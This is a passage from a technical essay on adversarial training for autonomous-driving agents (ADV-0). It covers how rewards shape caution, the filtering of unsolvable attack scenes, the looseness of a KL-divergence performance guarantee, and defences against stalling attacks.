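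In recorded traffic, egos trained with full ADV-0 completed 74.2 per cent of their routes, compared with 69.2 per cent for those trained on recorded traffic alone. Fewer violations could explain this gain. If the safety cost counts runs that end in a violation, about 11 fewer runs in 100 ended that way. If each violation would have cut off half a route, avoiding them would add 5.4 points of completion, slightly more than the 5-point gain. The egos clearly did not become so timid that their overall progress suffered, but these averages could hide a small rise in stalls.

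How much caution an ego should learn depends on the reward. Suppose that it has stopped after 20 metres on the 60-metre route. Staying there is worth 20 points. If it goes, it either arrives, for 67 points, or crashes after another 2 metres, for 12. Under the ADV-0 reward, staying is better only when the chance of a crash is above

$$p=\frac{67-20}{67-12}=\frac{47}{55}\approx 85\%$$

An ego that learns this reward well should keep driving despite considerable danger. With the penalty of 1.1 million points, which corresponded to one crash per 1,000 kilometres, the threshold drops to about one in 23,000. An attacker could then hold the ego in place with a car that poses almost no threat. A more cautious ego can therefore be easier to stall, and I expect this problem to grow as developers move from research rewards to penalties suitable for real roads.

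Srinivasan and colleagues first rewarded their highway agent for every second at a positive speed. Even without an attacker, this made the agent too conservative, though it learned to avoid collisions, so they switched to rewarding acceleration and high speed. When they later retrained the agent among adversarial cars, it earned more reward and lasted longer than the original over 100 test runs. Lasting longer is a poor measure of progress, however, because a slow car can also last a long time. Sharif and Marijan also retrained their victim cars with the hostile car still present.

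Attacks that no driver could survive may also make the ego too cautious. Mei and colleagues argue that when a crash is unavoidable, every action gets a similarly bad return, so the ego cannot learn which action was better. It may then drive too conservatively, or its training may collapse.

To see how common such attacks are, Mei and colleagues ran their expert driver against every candidate trajectory from an ordinary traffic model, 32 in each of 480 scenes. The expert failed against 606 of about 15,360, or 4 per cent. That is more than one per scene on average, so an attacker that looks for the worst of 32 candidates may repeatedly choose one that the expert fails against. After they trained the model to prefer solvable trajectories, the number of failures fell to 20. The traffic remained about as dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after.

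The full method also predicts the ego's chance of success in each scene and trains more often on scenes where that chance is low. This makes the filter especially important, because without it unsolvable scenes would be among those the ego practised most. The method needed up to 40.6 per cent fewer training steps than the baselines, and it reduced collisions and raised route completion in both ordinary and adversarial traffic. These results come from the filter and the choice of scenes together, so they do not show how much caution the filter alone prevented.

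A scene passes the filter only if the expert completes at least 85 per cent of the route, so the filter also removes scenes where the road stays blocked. ADV-0 could adopt the same rule and keep its return-based labels. The ego would still meet cars that block it for a while, but it would benefit from setting off again.

### How much the theoretical guarantee is worth

Nie and colleagues prove a lower limit on how well an ego trained against ADV-0 will do in real traffic:

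$$J(\pi,\text{real})\ge J(\pi,\text{attack})-\frac{\gamma\sqrt2}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max}\sqrt{D}$$

The two values of $J$ are the expected returns in real and adversarial traffic. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the attacker's traffic model has moved from the traffic prior. $V_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the return, equal to the largest one-step reward divided by $1-\gamma$.

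With the discount factor of 0.99 used in the experiments, the fraction is $0.99\times1.414/0.01$, or about 140. All returns lie between $-V_{\max}$ and $V_{\max}$, so no two can differ by more than $2V_{\max}$. The guarantee therefore rules nothing out unless

$$140\sqrt D<2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad D<0.0002$$

A useful guarantee needs a far smaller divergence. The largest one-step reward is about 11 points, earned by arriving at 36 km/h, so $V_{\max}$ is about 1,100. $D$ would have to be below about one ten-millionth for the deduction to be smaller than the ego's average return of 46.

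Nie and colleagues report a "KL drift" of 0.27 after two million training steps. This may not be the $D$ in the formula, because they do not define it and also report a value for CAT, whose traffic model never changes. If it is, the deduction is about 73 times $V_{\max}$. A companion result bounds the safety cost in real traffic, but the bound has a factor of about 14,000, while the safety cost of a run that ends at its first violation cannot exceed 1.

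Much of this looseness is avoidable. The proof charges for the divergence at every time step, but ADV-0 chooses the other car's trajectory only once, before the run starts. A standard inequality for a single random choice gives

$$J(\pi,\text{real})\ge J(\pi,\text{attack})-(G_{\max}-G_{\min})\sqrt{D/2}$$

where $G_{\max}$ and $G_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. On the 60-metre route, these are 67 and −10. With $D=0.27$, the deduction is about 28 points, so an ego with a return of 43 under attack would be sure of at least 15 on average. This is still a weak promise, but it does exclude some outcomes.

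Both versions assume that the traffic prior matches real traffic. Nie and colleagues call a related assumption strong and describe the guarantee as covering any real traffic close enough to the prior. But their proof uses the prior in place of real traffic. If the two differ, the formula must also subtract a term for that difference, which nobody has measured.

The guarantee also applies only to the average return. A situation that arises once in 100,000 trips barely affects that average, so an ego could fail in it every time and still satisfy the inequality. I would rely on the tests in held-out scenes and treat the theorem as a reason to keep the attacker close to realistic traffic.

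### Other defences

An ego that trains against a single attacker may adapt to that attacker's behaviour instead of learning to drive safely. One remedy is to train it against a population of attackers, using different ones in different runs. Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) studied such populations in *Robust Reinforcement Learning Using Adversarial Populations*, which Nie and colleagues cite when they warn about overfitting to particular kinds of collision. The poor result with a frozen attacker is a reason to consider this remedy.

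ADV-0 already provides some variety, because algorithms such as TD3 reuse stored runs and the ego keeps learning from runs against recent versions of the attacker. But the six final versions lowered the same ego's return by almost equal amounts, which suggests they may be too alike to make a good population. A better population for covering stalls would combine attackers with different aims, such as causing collisions, blocking the road and placing harmless objects beside it.

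The path-correcting controller described earlier defends against a different threat, tampering with the steering. Wu and colleagues first tried adversarial training against this tampering, both by fine-tuning the agent and by adding new network modules for new attacks. These defences removed some weaknesses, but they overfitted and relied on knowing the attack in advance. Wu and colleagues then turned to the controller, which steps in when the car's motion does not match its commands. In hostile traffic, the car's motion matches its commands even when it swerves or stalls, so the controller would not step in.

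To end a stall, a planner could check whether the car still has a reason to wait. It could start a timer once the road ahead is clear, then let the car creep forward while it keeps watching for traffic. At 1 metre per second, with braking of 4 metres per second squared, a car stops within about 13 centimetres, not counting its reaction time. The car could therefore use the narrower, speed-dependent safety margin that Wan and colleagues suggested, which might get it moving again when boxes beside the lane make the way look blocked. Creeping would be a poor idea in the middle of a junction with fast cross traffic, where even a slow movement can put the car in another driver's path.

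Creeping could also give an attacker a new way to stall the car. A car that inches forward whenever the road seems clear may stop again each time someone approaches, so an attacker who can react to it could make it stop repeatedly. Testing this defence properly would require an attacker that, unlike the one in ADV-0, chooses its movements during the run.

Remote assistance is a sensible last resort for a single stalled car, because a remote operator can judge an unusual scene that the car's software cannot resolve. But an attack that stalled many cars at once could overload the operators, as the San Francisco power cut did to Waymo's remote staff. Remote help therefore works best when stalls are rare, and cars still need to be able to recover from most stalls on their own.
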